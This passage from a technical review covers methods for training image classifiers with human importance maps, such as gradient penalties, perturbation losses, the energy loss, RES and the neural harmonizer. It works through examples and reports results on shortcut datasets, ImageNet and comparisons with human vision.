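Besides the 5×5-pixel images, Ross and colleagues tested the loss on two datasets with a planted shortcut. One of them, Decoy MNIST, consists of small images of handwritten digits with a 4×4-pixel grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. A small network trained without the penalty reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test set. The same network reached 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy matched that 96% baseline.

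The other dataset joins four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumours. Removing the flower measurements from the test set cut accuracy from 92% to 81%. After training with a penalty on those four inputs, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. In both datasets a program can mark the shortcut exactly, so these experiments tested the loss with perfect annotations.

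On the 5×5-pixel images, the network switched rules when about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, had masks. Fifty masks were enough when every training batch included some of them. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of the two rules, so a penalty can reduce reliance on a shortcut without removing it.

Ross and colleagues also describe a version without annotators. They train a network, mark the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and train again. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the baseline accuracy, but by the last repetition the network had started to use some of the decoy squares again. A person still has to decide which of the resulting classifiers relies on acceptable features.

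### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has only two inputs, $a$ for the bird and $b$ for the background. Each is 1 when it looks like the waterbird kind and −1 when it looks like the landbird kind. The classifier computes a score called the logit, $z=2a+2b$, and turns it into a probability of "waterbird", $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The mask marks $b$ as irrelevant. Since the two classes have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the penalty for one example, before multiplying by $\lambda_1$, is

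$$\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]\Big)^2=\Big((1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial b}\Big)^2$$

For a waterbird over water, $a=b=1$, the logit is 4 and $p$ is 0.982. The logit changes by 2 for each unit of $b$, so the penalty is (−0.964 × 2)², or about 3.72. A classifier with logit $4a$ gives the same probability for this picture, and so has the same loss on the label, but its penalty is 0 because its logit doesn't depend on $b$.

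When the same bird is on land, $a=1$ and $b=-1$. The first classifier's logit is then 0, so $p=0.5$ and the factor $1-2p$ is 0. This makes the penalty 0 even though the classifier still uses $b$, since changing the background cut the probability from 0.98 to 0.50. This happens because the loss adds the log-probabilities of both classes, and at $p=0.5$ any small change raises one as fast as it lowers the other.

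Penalising the gradient of $p$ itself would instead make the penalty small when the classifier is confident, because the probability then hardly responds to small changes. The penalty would be 0.25 for the bird on land but only about 0.001 for the bird over water. Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked best in practice. The factor $1-2p$ also means that training can lower the penalty by making the classifier less confident, without reducing its use of $b$. The classification loss discourages this, which is one reason the balance between the terms matters.

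For a classifier this simple, a zero penalty on one picture does little harm, because other pictures would reveal the dependence on $b$. But a more flexible classifier can have a zero penalty on all of them. Suppose $b$ is always $1$ or $-1$ in training, and the logit is $2a+3b-b^3$. At both values of $b$ the logit equals $2a+2b$, so this classifier gives the same answers as the first one on every training picture. Its slope with respect to $b$ is $3-3b^2$, which is zero at both values. The penalty is therefore zero throughout training, even though the classifier depends on the background as much as before.

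A penalty on local gradients limits how much the model's output changes when a training picture changes slightly. It limits the effect of a large change, such as replacing a lake with a forest, only if the model's function is reasonably smooth between the two pictures.

### Changing the unmarked pixels

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection to gradient penalties in general. They fitted a small network to points in a plane and marked the vertical coordinate as irrelevant, so the boundary between the classes should have been a vertical line. With the gradient penalty, the boundary was nearly vertical around every training point but curved overall. It became straight only under strong weight decay, which makes the whole function smoother.

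They also analysed a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting model that is easier to study than a network. With a gradient penalty, they derived a lower bound on how much the output changes with the irrelevant input. This bound shrinks only as the fitted function becomes smoother overall. The derivation uses some approximations, so it is better read as an explanation of the curved boundary than as a guarantee about large networks.

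Their alternative is to train directly on changed pictures. With $m$ equal to 1 on irrelevant pixels and $\odot$ denoting multiplication pixel by pixel, they minimise

$$\sum_n\Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big\}$$

The first part is the ordinary loss $\ell$. The second is the highest loss that can result from changing each irrelevant pixel by at most $\kappa$. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two.

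In the worked example, if $b$ can move by up to 2 for the waterbird over water, the logit $2a+2b$ falls to 0 in the worst case, and that classifier's loss rises from 0.02 to 0.69. The loss of the classifier with logit $4a$ stays at 0.02. The classifier with the cubic term is now penalized too, because its loss also rises to at least 0.69.

Finding the most damaging change for a real network is hard. Heo and colleagues try random noise, a step-by-step search called projected gradient descent, and interval bounds. The last method passes a range of values for each pixel through the network to calculate limits the output can't exceed, but it works well only for small networks.

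All three have trouble when the irrelevant region is large. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which $D$ irrelevant inputs each predict the answer perfectly, while the one relevant input is slightly noisy, with variance $1/K$. After training with random noise on the irrelevant inputs, the relevant one receives a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, the weight is 0.5 for ten irrelevant inputs but 0.01 for 990, because averaging that many inputs cancels most of the added noise.

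They compared the methods by accuracy on the worst group of test pictures:

| Training | Digits beside a decoy | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Searched changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Searched changes and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
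| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The digits come from a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the picture. Combining the two methods worked far better here than using either alone, and the gradients suggest this is because the methods have complementary faults. The gradient penalty flattened the response to everything, so the typical gradient in the decoy half was tiny (0.0023) but still 26% as large as the gradient in the digit half. Under interval bounds, the decoy gradient was much larger (6.7) but only 5% as large as the digit gradient.

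The advantage of perturbation is harder to judge on the leaf images. Heo and colleagues had no pictures from outside the laboratory, so they tested on the same kind of picture with the background replaced by a constant colour. A classifier trained on altered backgrounds has already seen images similar to those in the test.

In the skin data, about half of the non-cancerous pictures contain a coloured patch, which the mask marks. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous pictures without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. Pictures of cancers never contain a patch, so a model trained without the penalty probably got some of them right by treating the missing patch as a sign of cancer. Combining the penalty with searched changes gave a better balance, with 69.6% on non-cancerous pictures without a patch and 70.4% on cancers, though the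 cancer figure is still nine points lower than with ordinary training.

Ross and colleagues had rejected perturbation because someone has to define suitable changes for each kind of data. That objection is still partly valid, because a classifier could learn to tolerate limited noise added to the lake while still telling the lake from a forest. If suitable backgrounds are available, a more direct method is to add edited copies to the training set, such as the same tern pasted onto a forest with the label unchanged. Another method, ActDiff, compares the network's internal activations on the full and the masked picture.

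### Rewarding the share of saliency inside the mask

A penalty outside the mask doesn't require any saliency inside it. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, use a loss that covers both. For a class $k$, let $A^+_k$ be the positive part of the saliency map and $M_k$ a mask that is 1 inside the boxes around objects of that class. Their energy loss is the negative of the share of positive saliency that falls inside:

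$$L_{\text{energy}}=-\frac{\sum_{h,w}M_{k,hw}\,A^+_{k,hw}}{\sum_{h,w}A^+_{k,hw}}$$

If a tern's head has a total saliency of 6, its wings 2 and the lake 2, the share inside the bird's mask is 0.8. Training can raise this share by moving saliency from the lake to any part of the bird. Because the energy loss is a ratio, multiplying the whole map by 0.1 doesn't change it, so a network can't lower the loss just by shrinking all its responses. However, the loss ignores negative saliency, so the loss for "waterbird" doesn't penalize a network for treating land in the background as evidence against that class.

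The researchers compared this loss with three others on PASCAL VOC and COCO. The first is a generalised form of Ross and colleagues' penalty. The second, the L1 loss, is the average absolute difference between the mask and the saliency map, after the map is scaled to a maximum of 1. It therefore pushes saliency towards 1 everywhere in the box, including the corners that contain only water. The third is a cross-entropy loss that also rewards high saliency throughout the mask but does not restrict saliency outside it.

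The energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification and the share of saliency inside the boxes, and the L1 loss gave the best trade-off between classification and IoU. This is unsurprising, since each loss optimizes nearly the same quantity as the score it did best on. A more informative check used the exact object outlines available for some VOC images. Within the boxes, the energy loss put more of the saliency on the object than the L1 loss did, although neither loss used outlines in training.

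The energy loss also worked with loosely drawn boxes. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10, 25 and 50%, its results hardly changed, while those of the L1 loss became markedly worse. The energy loss needed few boxes, too. With 25 annotated pictures (1% of the VOC training set), the share of saliency inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, and F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by only 0.3. Annotating 10% of the pictures worked about as well as annotating all of them.

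These figures mostly describe the saliency maps. Rao and colleagues found that improving localisation generally made classification somewhat worse on ordinary test pictures, though some of their networks improved on both. They suggest that context such as a typical background is still useful when the test pictures resemble the training pictures.

They tested classification under misleading context on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background. With boxes for 1% of the training pictures, accuracy on waterbirds on land backgrounds rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss. They also reversed the task, so the classifier had to name the background and the mask covered everything outside the box. Worst-group accuracy then rose from 56.6% to 62.8% with the energy loss, which suggests that the gain doesn't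 depend on a general preference for objects.

This is evidence that the classifier really changed what it uses, because accuracy under a changed background doesn't depend on any saliency method. But 56.1% is not much better than guessing between two classes, so the background must still have had a strong influence.

### Matching a human map and allowing for its errors

Losses that measure a distance between a network's map and a human one can use a graded human map as easily as a mask. The methods of Heo and colleagues and Ross and colleagues need only a list of irrelevant pixels, but a distance loss can also use the fact that nine people out of ten marked a tern's bill and three marked its wing. Examples include the neural harmonizer, which Fel and colleagues use to train networks on ClickMe maps, and HINT, which rewards a network when its Grad-CAM maps resemble human ones. Such losses also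 train the network to match any errors in the human map.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) designed the loss in *RES* for imprecise annotations. They list three faults in these annotations: hand-drawn boundaries are inaccurate; annotators tend to stop once they have marked enough to justify the label, so they leave out other relevant regions; and masks are binary, while saliency maps are continuous.

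They start with two masks, $F$ for pixels that should matter and $C$ for pixels that should not, and combine them into $H=F-C$. A pixel in $H$ is 1, −1, or 0 if nobody marked it. The full loss for a picture with saliency map $M$ is

$$\max\big\{0,\ \big\|(\hat M-H)\cdot\mathbf 1(H\neq0)\big\|-\alpha\big\}+d\big(M\cdot\mathbf 1(H\neq0),\ h(F,C)\cdot\mathbf 1(H\neq0)\big)$$

The first part converts the saliency map into a binary map $\hat M$, which is 1 where saliency is above a threshold and −1 where it is below, and compares it with the annotators' marks. Training also adjusts the threshold. Disagreement up to the tolerance $\alpha$ is not penalized, to allow for annotation errors.

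The second part uses a distance $d$ to compare the continuous saliency map with a softened version of the marks, $h(F,C)$. The softening is either a fixed blur or a set of filters that the network learns, and it makes the target change more gradually near a drawn edge. The factor $\mathbf 1(H\neq 0)$ in both parts is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest, so unmarked pixels don't contribute to the loss. If an annotator marks a tern's head as relevant and part of the lake as irrelevant, the classifier can still use the tail without penalty.

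That is a sensible way to treat missing marks, but it gives less protection than a complete outline, because any part of the lake that the annotator didn't mark as irrelevant goes unpenalized, just like the tail.

Gao and colleagues trained on 100 annotated pictures for each of two tasks and repeated every experiment five times. When the task was to tell men from women in photographs, ordinary training reached 68.4% accuracy, a plain cross-entropy loss 69.3%, a plain L1 loss 70.0%, and RES with a fixed blur 71.3%. When it was to tell natural from urban scenes, the figures were 93.4%, 94.9%, 95.0% and 95.9%, in the same order. RES beat L1, the better of the two simpler losses, by only about a point on each task, and the L1 result on the first task varied by about 1.5 points between runs.

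The difference was clearer with 10 or 20 training pictures, where both simpler losses did worse than ordinary training and RES did better. Gao and colleagues attribute the simpler losses' worse results to overfitting to errors in the few masks available. RES also raised IoU with human marks from 13.7% to as much as 23.6% on the first task, but IoU measures plausibility, which the loss directly rewards.

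Later methods go further in correcting the target. MAGI, according to the summary in *DUE* (2024), uses a generative model to handle several noisy and incomplete annotations. ALIGN, introduced in *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), replaces the human mask with one learned by a second network. This network is trained to find a region that makes the classifier confident when shown alone and unsure when removed, and the classifier then learns to match its Grad-CAM maps to that region. ALIGN outperformed six alternatives overall on two collections of pictures from different sources, but none of the six trains on human masks, so the comparison doesn't show whether ALIGN is better than an energy loss or a gradient penalty with good annotations.

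### How the methods compare in practice

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the most systematic comparison of these approaches. It describes training as a four-step loop in which a person corrects the classifier's explanations. "Select" chooses pictures to show the person, "Explain" produces a prediction and a saliency map, "Obtain" collects the person's correction, and "Revise" uses that correction to change the classifier. Revision can penalise the classifier for relying on the wrong regions, reward it for relying on the right ones, or add edited pictures to the training data.

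The typology is useful because methods with different names often differ in only one step. Of the six methods the researchers compared, three use Ross and colleagues' penalty with different saliency methods: input gradients, Grad-CAM, and influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would change the trained network. A fourth penalises contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the part due to a chosen region and the rest. The other two are HINT and a method that adds copies of the training pictures in which the shortcut is randomised.

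They used Decoy MNIST and a version with pictures of clothing. The table also gives the change in accuracy on the digits when the mask was a small rectangle that touched neither the digit nor the grey square:

| Method | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing | Change with meaningless masks | Training time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9% | 58.3% | | 96 s |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | +3.3 | 492 s |
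| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | −4.2 | 291 s |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | −22.1 | 1,009 s |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | +17.8 | 451 s |
| Reward for Grad-CAM (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | +4.1 | 286 s |
| Edited copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | +0.3 | 178 s |

With correct masks, nearly every method worked on the digits. The reward gave no improvement on the clothing pictures, which were harder. Friedrich and colleagues think that rewarding the right region wasn't enough to overcome the shortcut. This is plausible because a network can use both the garment and the square.

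The penalty on contextual decomposition gained almost as much from meaningless masks as from correct ones (18.2 points), so we can't credit the annotations for its improvement on the digits. The large loss for influence functions varied enormously between runs, probably because training sometimes collapsed. The differences for input gradients, Grad-CAM and HINT were no larger than the variation between runs.

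The extra training time comes mostly from second derivatives. A gradient penalty contains the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Reducing the penalty requires information about how each weight changes that derivative, which is a mixed derivative, $\partial^2/\partial\theta\,\partial x$. Software can compute this information by differentiating through the backward pass, without storing every combination of weight and pixel, but each training step takes longer. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, the input-gradient penalty took about five times as long as ordinary training. Grad-CAM took three times as long, since its gradients only go back to the last convolutional layer. Adding edited copies only doubled the amount of data.

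Rao and colleagues reduce the computation needed by calculating the loss for one randomly chosen class per picture and computing saliency at a deeper layer. Using one intermediate layer gave similar improvements in the detailed pixel-level maps and made training 1.7 times as fast.

The choice of saliency method also affects what the result means. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the shortcut region each trained network's saliency maps highlighted, using input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME hides parts of a picture and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. It isn't differentiable, so no loss used it. On the digits, a penalty on input gradients cut the highlighted share from 23% to 0% when measured with input gradients, from 39% to 13% with Grad-CAM, and from 60% to 32% with LIME. The network had evidently changed in ways that all three methods detect, but measuring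 with the method used in training greatly exaggerated the change.

Their results on skin lesions are a stronger warning that a network's maps may change more than what the network uses. A Grad-CAM penalty reduced the share of the coloured patches highlighted in the maps from 35% to 1%, while accuracy on pictures without patches stayed at 88.4%. Networks were more accurate when the non-cancerous test pictures contained patches, and the penalty narrowed this gap only from 4.6 to 3.9 points. Heo and colleagues note that pictures with patches may be easier to classify, so the gap doesn't measure reliance precisely. Still, one would expect the gap to change more if the network's use of the patches had fallen as much as their highlighted share.

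The weight of the penalty is hard to set. Researchers normally choose such values by accuracy on held-out pictures, but if those pictures contain the same shortcut, the most accurate model may be one that still uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the classification and explanation terms are about equal, and report that being wrong by a factor of ten has little effect. Friedrich and colleagues' best values on the digits ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, depending on the method. They chose these values by accuracy on the test set, where the shortcut did not work. Someone with a real shortcut to remove usually has no such test set, so the accuracies in the table are probably optimistic.

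Incomplete masks hurt the input-gradient penalty much less than they hurt training on edited copies. When only half of the grey square was marked, the penalty still gained 19.6 points on the digits, against 19.9 with the full mask. The gain from edited copies fell from 20.0 points to 6.7, because half the square remained in every copy. The penalty also needed only a few dozen masks, considerably fewer than edited copies needed.

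A half-marked square is a mild problem because the mask still marks the right shortcut. A mask can also miss a shortcut entirely. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches in the skin pictures, the saliency maps highlighted the dark corners in some of the photographs. Nobody had marked those corners, so the penalty did not discourage the network from using them.

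## Do classifiers trained on human importance maps become more accurate and more human-like?

ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, has no single known shortcut that masks could teach a classifier to ignore, unlike datasets in which a grey square beside a digit gives away the answer. Researchers who train on human maps of these photographs therefore look for higher overall accuracy or more human-like behaviour. Most of this work uses the ClickMe maps, in which players painted the parts they found informative, and most of it comes from Thomas Serre's laboratory at Brown University and its collaborators.

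### An attention network trained with ClickMe maps

In the first large test, Linsley and colleagues added a component called global-and-local attention (GALA) to six layers of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. At these layers, the network represents the picture as a 14 × 14 grid of cells, with many features in each cell. GALA multiplies every feature in every cell by a number between −1 and 1. It computes these multipliers from the average of each feature over the whole picture and the contents of each cell. A multiplier near zero removes the feature from that cell.

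The network can learn the multipliers from the labels alone. To supervise them with human maps, the researchers add a second term to the classification loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{R^{l}}{\|R^{l}\|_2}-\frac{A^{l}}{\|A^{l}\|_2}\right\|_2$$

Here $R^l$ is the ClickMe map, reduced to the size of the grid at layer $l$, and $A^l$ gives the overall size of the multipliers in each cell. Dividing each map by its own length means that only the pattern matters.

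Linsley and colleagues trained the networks from scratch on the pictures that had ClickMe maps and tested them on held-out pictures. When they added the maps to training, top-1 error, the share of pictures for which the network's first choice is wrong, fell from 53.9% to 49.3%, and the map score rose from 64% to 89%. The map score is the network's rank correlation with a ClickMe map divided by 0.58, the average correlation between two players. The paper calls it the fraction of human map variability explained, but it is a ratio of correlations, so a score of 89% means a correlation of about 0.51. Two players' maps of unrelated pictures correlate at 0.18, so a map that has nothing to do with the picture can score about 31%.

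| Network | Extra supervision | Top-1 error, ClickMe pictures | Map score | Top-1 error, full ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 63.7% | 43.6% | 28.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ClickMe maps | 61.3% | 31.2% | |
| GALA | None | 53.9% | 64.2% | 27.3% |
| GALA | Boxes around the ClickMe maps | 58.1% | 76.4% | 27.2% |
| GALA | ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 88.6% | 26.2% |

On the ClickMe pictures, adding the attention component reduced error by 9.8 points, and training with human maps reduced it by another 4.6. Replacing each map with a box drawn around it raised the map score by 12 points but left error 4 points higher than with no human supervision. Closer agreement with people therefore doesn't guarantee better classification, and the detail inside the box seems to matter.

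When the researchers applied the maps directly to the features of an ordinary ResNet-50, the map score fell to the level of an unrelated picture. That network evidently didn't learn the human pattern, so its slightly lower top-1 error is weak evidence that the maps help, especially since its top-5 error was slightly higher.

The gain was much smaller on the full ImageNet training set, where the maps lowered the error by 1.1 points. A smaller gain is expected if human maps act as a prior, since a prior helps most when labelled examples are scarce. But only about 16% of the images in that experiment had maps, which also limited how much the maps could help.

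ClickMe training also improved GALA's attention maps on photographs from another collection, COCO. Across 2,055 pictures of animals and vehicles, the maps had an IoU of 0.26 with the objects' outlines after ClickMe training and 0.03 without it. But the loss trains these maps directly, and a large multiplier in a cell doesn't guarantee that later layers use that cell to choose the label.

### Agreement with people across 84 networks

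Fel and colleagues first measured how closely networks match people when trained without human importance maps. They computed input-gradient maps for 84 networks trained on ImageNet, correlated each map with the average ClickMe map of the same picture, and divided the result by the human ceiling of 0.66.

The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, reached an alignment of 38%, or a correlation of about 0.25. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 generally agreed less with people. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy of the 84 networks, at 85.8%, but an alignment of only 22%. BagNet33, which classifies pictures from small patches, had the same alignment and an accuracy of 63%. The researchers found a similar trade-off with the maps from Clicktionary, ClickMe's two-player predecessor.

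Fel and colleagues suggest that the newer networks may have become better than people at the task by using evidence that people don't use, or that they may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels contain errors. They consider the second explanation at least as likely. Comparing maps can't show which is correct, because relying on a background texture would lower the score whether the texture was useful or misleading.

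Part of the trade-off could also come from the measurement. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found that gradients often contain fine-grained artefacts that vary with the network's architecture. A network could therefore score poorly because its gradients are noisy, even if it uses the same parts of the picture as people. This noise can't be the whole explanation, because Fel and colleagues still found the trade-off after shrinking the maps by a factor of 16, which removes most fine detail.

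Centre bias is harder to dismiss, because the average ClickMe map scored higher than half of the networks. Part of the difference between 22% and 38% could therefore come from how strongly each network's gradients favour the middle of the image.

### The neural harmonizer

To raise both alignment and accuracy, Fel and colleagues designed the neural harmonizer, a loss that can be added to any network that allows gradients to be computed. It compares the network's gradient map $g$ with the human map $\phi$ at $N$ levels of detail:

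$$L=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|z\big(P_i(g)\big)^{+}-z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^{+}\Big\|_2+L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

$P_i$ is the map at level $i$ of a Gaussian pyramid, a series of copies, each blurrier and smaller than the one before. ClickMe players painted quickly with a broad cursor, so their maps aren't precise to the pixel. A player's mark slightly to the left of a tern's bill may not overlap with a gradient exactly on the bill at the finest level, but the two overlap at a coarser one.

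The function $z$ standardises each map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and the plus sign keeps only the positive values. Without standardisation, the loss would depend on the overall size of the gradients, which is unrelated to where they point and can make training unstable.

Suppose the human map at one level has values of 0.9 for the tern's head, 0.3 for its wing, 0.3 for its tail and 0.1 for the water. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the standardised values are 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. Only the head remains, because only its value is positive. A gradient map of 0.009, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.001 gives the same result, although its values are a hundred times smaller.

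A gradient map with 0.9 for the head, 0.3 for the wing, 0.1 for the tail and 0.3 for the water also matches perfectly. The water has three times the saliency of the tail, but the loss doesn't penalize this because both are below average. The harmonizer therefore moves the peaks of the network's map towards the places people consider most important. It is less effective than a penalty on saliency outside an outline at stopping a network from making moderate use of the background.

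The researchers trained four networks on all of ImageNet, adding the harmonizer term only for pictures with ClickMe maps. The largest change was in the vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides the picture into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others. Its alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% (a correlation of about 0.19 to 0.48), and its accuracy rose by 4 points. Two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, improved similarly, while a third, EfficientNetB0, became much better aligned but hardly more accurate.

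Centre bias can't explain an alignment of 72.6%, because the average ClickMe map scored below 38%. The accuracy gain is less certain. Fel and colleagues confirmed that their training recipe without the harmonizer matched the published accuracy of VGG16 and ResNet50, but they don't mention checking this for the ViT, so some of its 4-point gain may come from the recipe.

### A different map of the same network

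The harmonizer trains a network's gradient maps to match ClickMe maps, and the alignment score measures the same match on new pictures. A high score therefore shows that the network learned a general pattern rather than only memorising the training maps. But it doesn't show that the network's decisions depend on the highlighted parts, because, as with gradient penalties, a network can still rely on the background even when its gradient there is small.

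Fel and colleagues also examined the ViT with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final representation. The rollout maps had a correlation of 0.393 with ClickMe maps for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonized one, so harmonization didn't make them more human-like. They suggest that the harmonizer changes how the network turns visual information into a decision, but not how it distributes attention. That may be right, but the measured effect of the training on this network then ranges from very large to none, depending on which map is used.

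### From visible features to decisions

A second experiment by Fel and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't use the networks' saliency maps. They showed 199 online participants greyscale photographs from ten categories, five of animals and five of vehicles. Each photograph revealed between 1% and 100% of the object pixels that Clicktionary players had considered important, with scrambled texture everywhere else. As in the test of the ClickMe maps, participants had 550 milliseconds to report whether the photograph contained an animal.

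The networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers counted an answer as "animal" if the network's top category among the 1,000 was an animal. For both people and networks, they plotted accuracy, relative to accuracy on the intact pictures, against the proportion of important features visible. The curves show how much of this information people and networks need to classify the pictures.

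More accurate networks again tended to be less human-like, and BagNet33 was the best match to people among the unharmonized ones. The harmonized ViT was an exception to this trend, as its curve resembled the human one. The ordinary ViT needed more of the features to reach the same relative accuracy.

This is stronger evidence than agreement between maps because it measures how the answers change when the visible evidence changes, and because the harmonizer was not trained on data about how people classify partly hidden pictures. Map agreement is also a poor substitute for this test. Among the unharmonized networks, alignment on the decision task correlated at only 0.21 with alignment with Clicktionary maps, which was not statistically significant, and at 0.51 with alignment with ClickMe maps.

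The test still favours a network trained on ClickMe. Players of both games preferred animals' faces, so a network that has learned to respond strongly to faces should do well when the face appears first. Scrambled texture always replaced the original background, so the experiment can't show whether the harmonized network would still use background cues, such as a lake, if they were present.

### Follow-ups on attacks, neurons and learning

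An adversarial attack is a small change to a picture that causes a network to misclassify it. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) searched for the smallest effective change to each of 1,000 photographs for 283 networks, and compared its location with the ClickMe map. The correlation was 0.38 for a network with 79.0% accuracy and −0.15 for the most accurate one, at 89.6%. Harmonized networks had higher correlations than any others. For example, attacks on them distorted only the face in a photograph of a monkey.

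These changes alter the network's output, which a saliency map alone can't show. But the search for them follows the network's gradients, which the harmonizer trained to be large where people had painted, so the result is only partly independent of the training.

The same laboratory also tested the networks on recordings from monkeys' brains, which are much further from the training data. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) used networks to predict how neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, respond to different parts of a photograph. Among 135 standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to make worse predictions. Six harmonized networks predicted the responses better than the best standard network.

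Training on human maps had clearly affected more than the networks' gradients. It is hard to say how far this extends to vision in general, because the recordings cover two monkeys and 14 photographs for each. The researchers also recorded from areas selected for their response to faces, although the neurons responded to other objects too. ClickMe players nearly always painted animals' faces, so greater sensitivity to faces could explain much of the improvement.

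An independent group found less benefit. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) asked people to learn a hidden rule from examples. In one task, 91 participants saw 120 pictures and had to work out which of two cartoon dinosaurs would want each item as a gift. One dinosaur might prefer metallic things. In the other task, 82 participants repeatedly chose between two pictures and learned which kinds earned more points.

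The researchers fitted simple models to each network's features, using the same examples the participants had seen, and tested how well these models predicted people's choices. Harmonized networks did better on the tasks on average than unharmonized ones, but they didn't consistently predict human choices better. Learning that metal objects belong together requires knowing what things are, and a map of where to look may add little to that knowledge.

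In this study, networks whose gradients agreed more with ClickMe maps tended to predict people's choices less well (a correlation of −0.48). Demircan and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of alignment may conflict, but the correlation could also come from other differences between the networks. The best predictors were CLIP models, which were trained to match hundreds of millions of pictures with their captions.

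### Does the trade-off hold for later networks?

The ClickMe researchers repeated the map comparison with a larger and newer set of networks in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). They found that alignment rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial attacks had the highest alignment, about 50%. This figure isn't directly comparable with DenseNet121's earlier 38%, because the later comparison used smoothed gradients.

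The downward trend has therefore held for gradient maps, at least as this laboratory measures them, but not for every comparison with people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports tests of a very large network on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The network classified the pictures by shape in 87% of cases, compared with 96% for people and 20–30% for most networks. Its pattern of errors was also the most human-like recorded up to that time.

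Other kinds of network also can't be ranked simply by how human-like they are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares the errors that models and people make on increasingly distorted pictures. Models trained on both images and language were the most consistently similar to people. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were under mild distortion, but the order reversed under severe distortion. None of the models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

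Networks can produce human-like gradient maps without training on human maps. Serrurier (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, studied networks whose output can't change faster than their input, and found that their gradient maps agree unusually well with human importance maps. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained versions of one network with different balances between classifying pictures and modelling what pictures look like. A mixture of the two goals gave better agreement with ClickMe maps than either goal alone, as it did on five other comparisons with people.

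Some of these methods make a network respond more smoothly to small changes, which tends to produce cleaner gradients. A higher ClickMe score may partly reflect this, so it isn't a reliable sign that a network has learned what people consider important. The practical value of saliency maps is also uncertain. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that the maps helped real users identify biases in simple cases but did little to help them understand models in complex ones.

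### Fine-tuning a transformer on human fixations

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained on gaze instead of deliberate judgements. He used SALICON's mouse-tracking maps of 10,000 pictures to fine-tune a ViT already trained on ImageNet classification. The loss rewarded attention-rollout maps that resembled the human maps, and a second term kept the network's final representation of each picture close to the original network's. Only the attention weights, about a third of the total, could change.

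Knights also trained a control on the same human maps after shuffling them, so that each picture had a map belonging to another picture. The control received the same amount of supervision and the same overall preference for the centre, but no information about the particular picture. The correctly paired maps produced better agreement with human fixations than the shuffled ones on all five measures. They also had more effect on three characteristics of human viewing:

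| Measure | People | Original ViT | Shuffled maps | Correct maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attention to people and animals over other objects | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Extra attention to small objects over large ones | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Spread of attention (entropy, in bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

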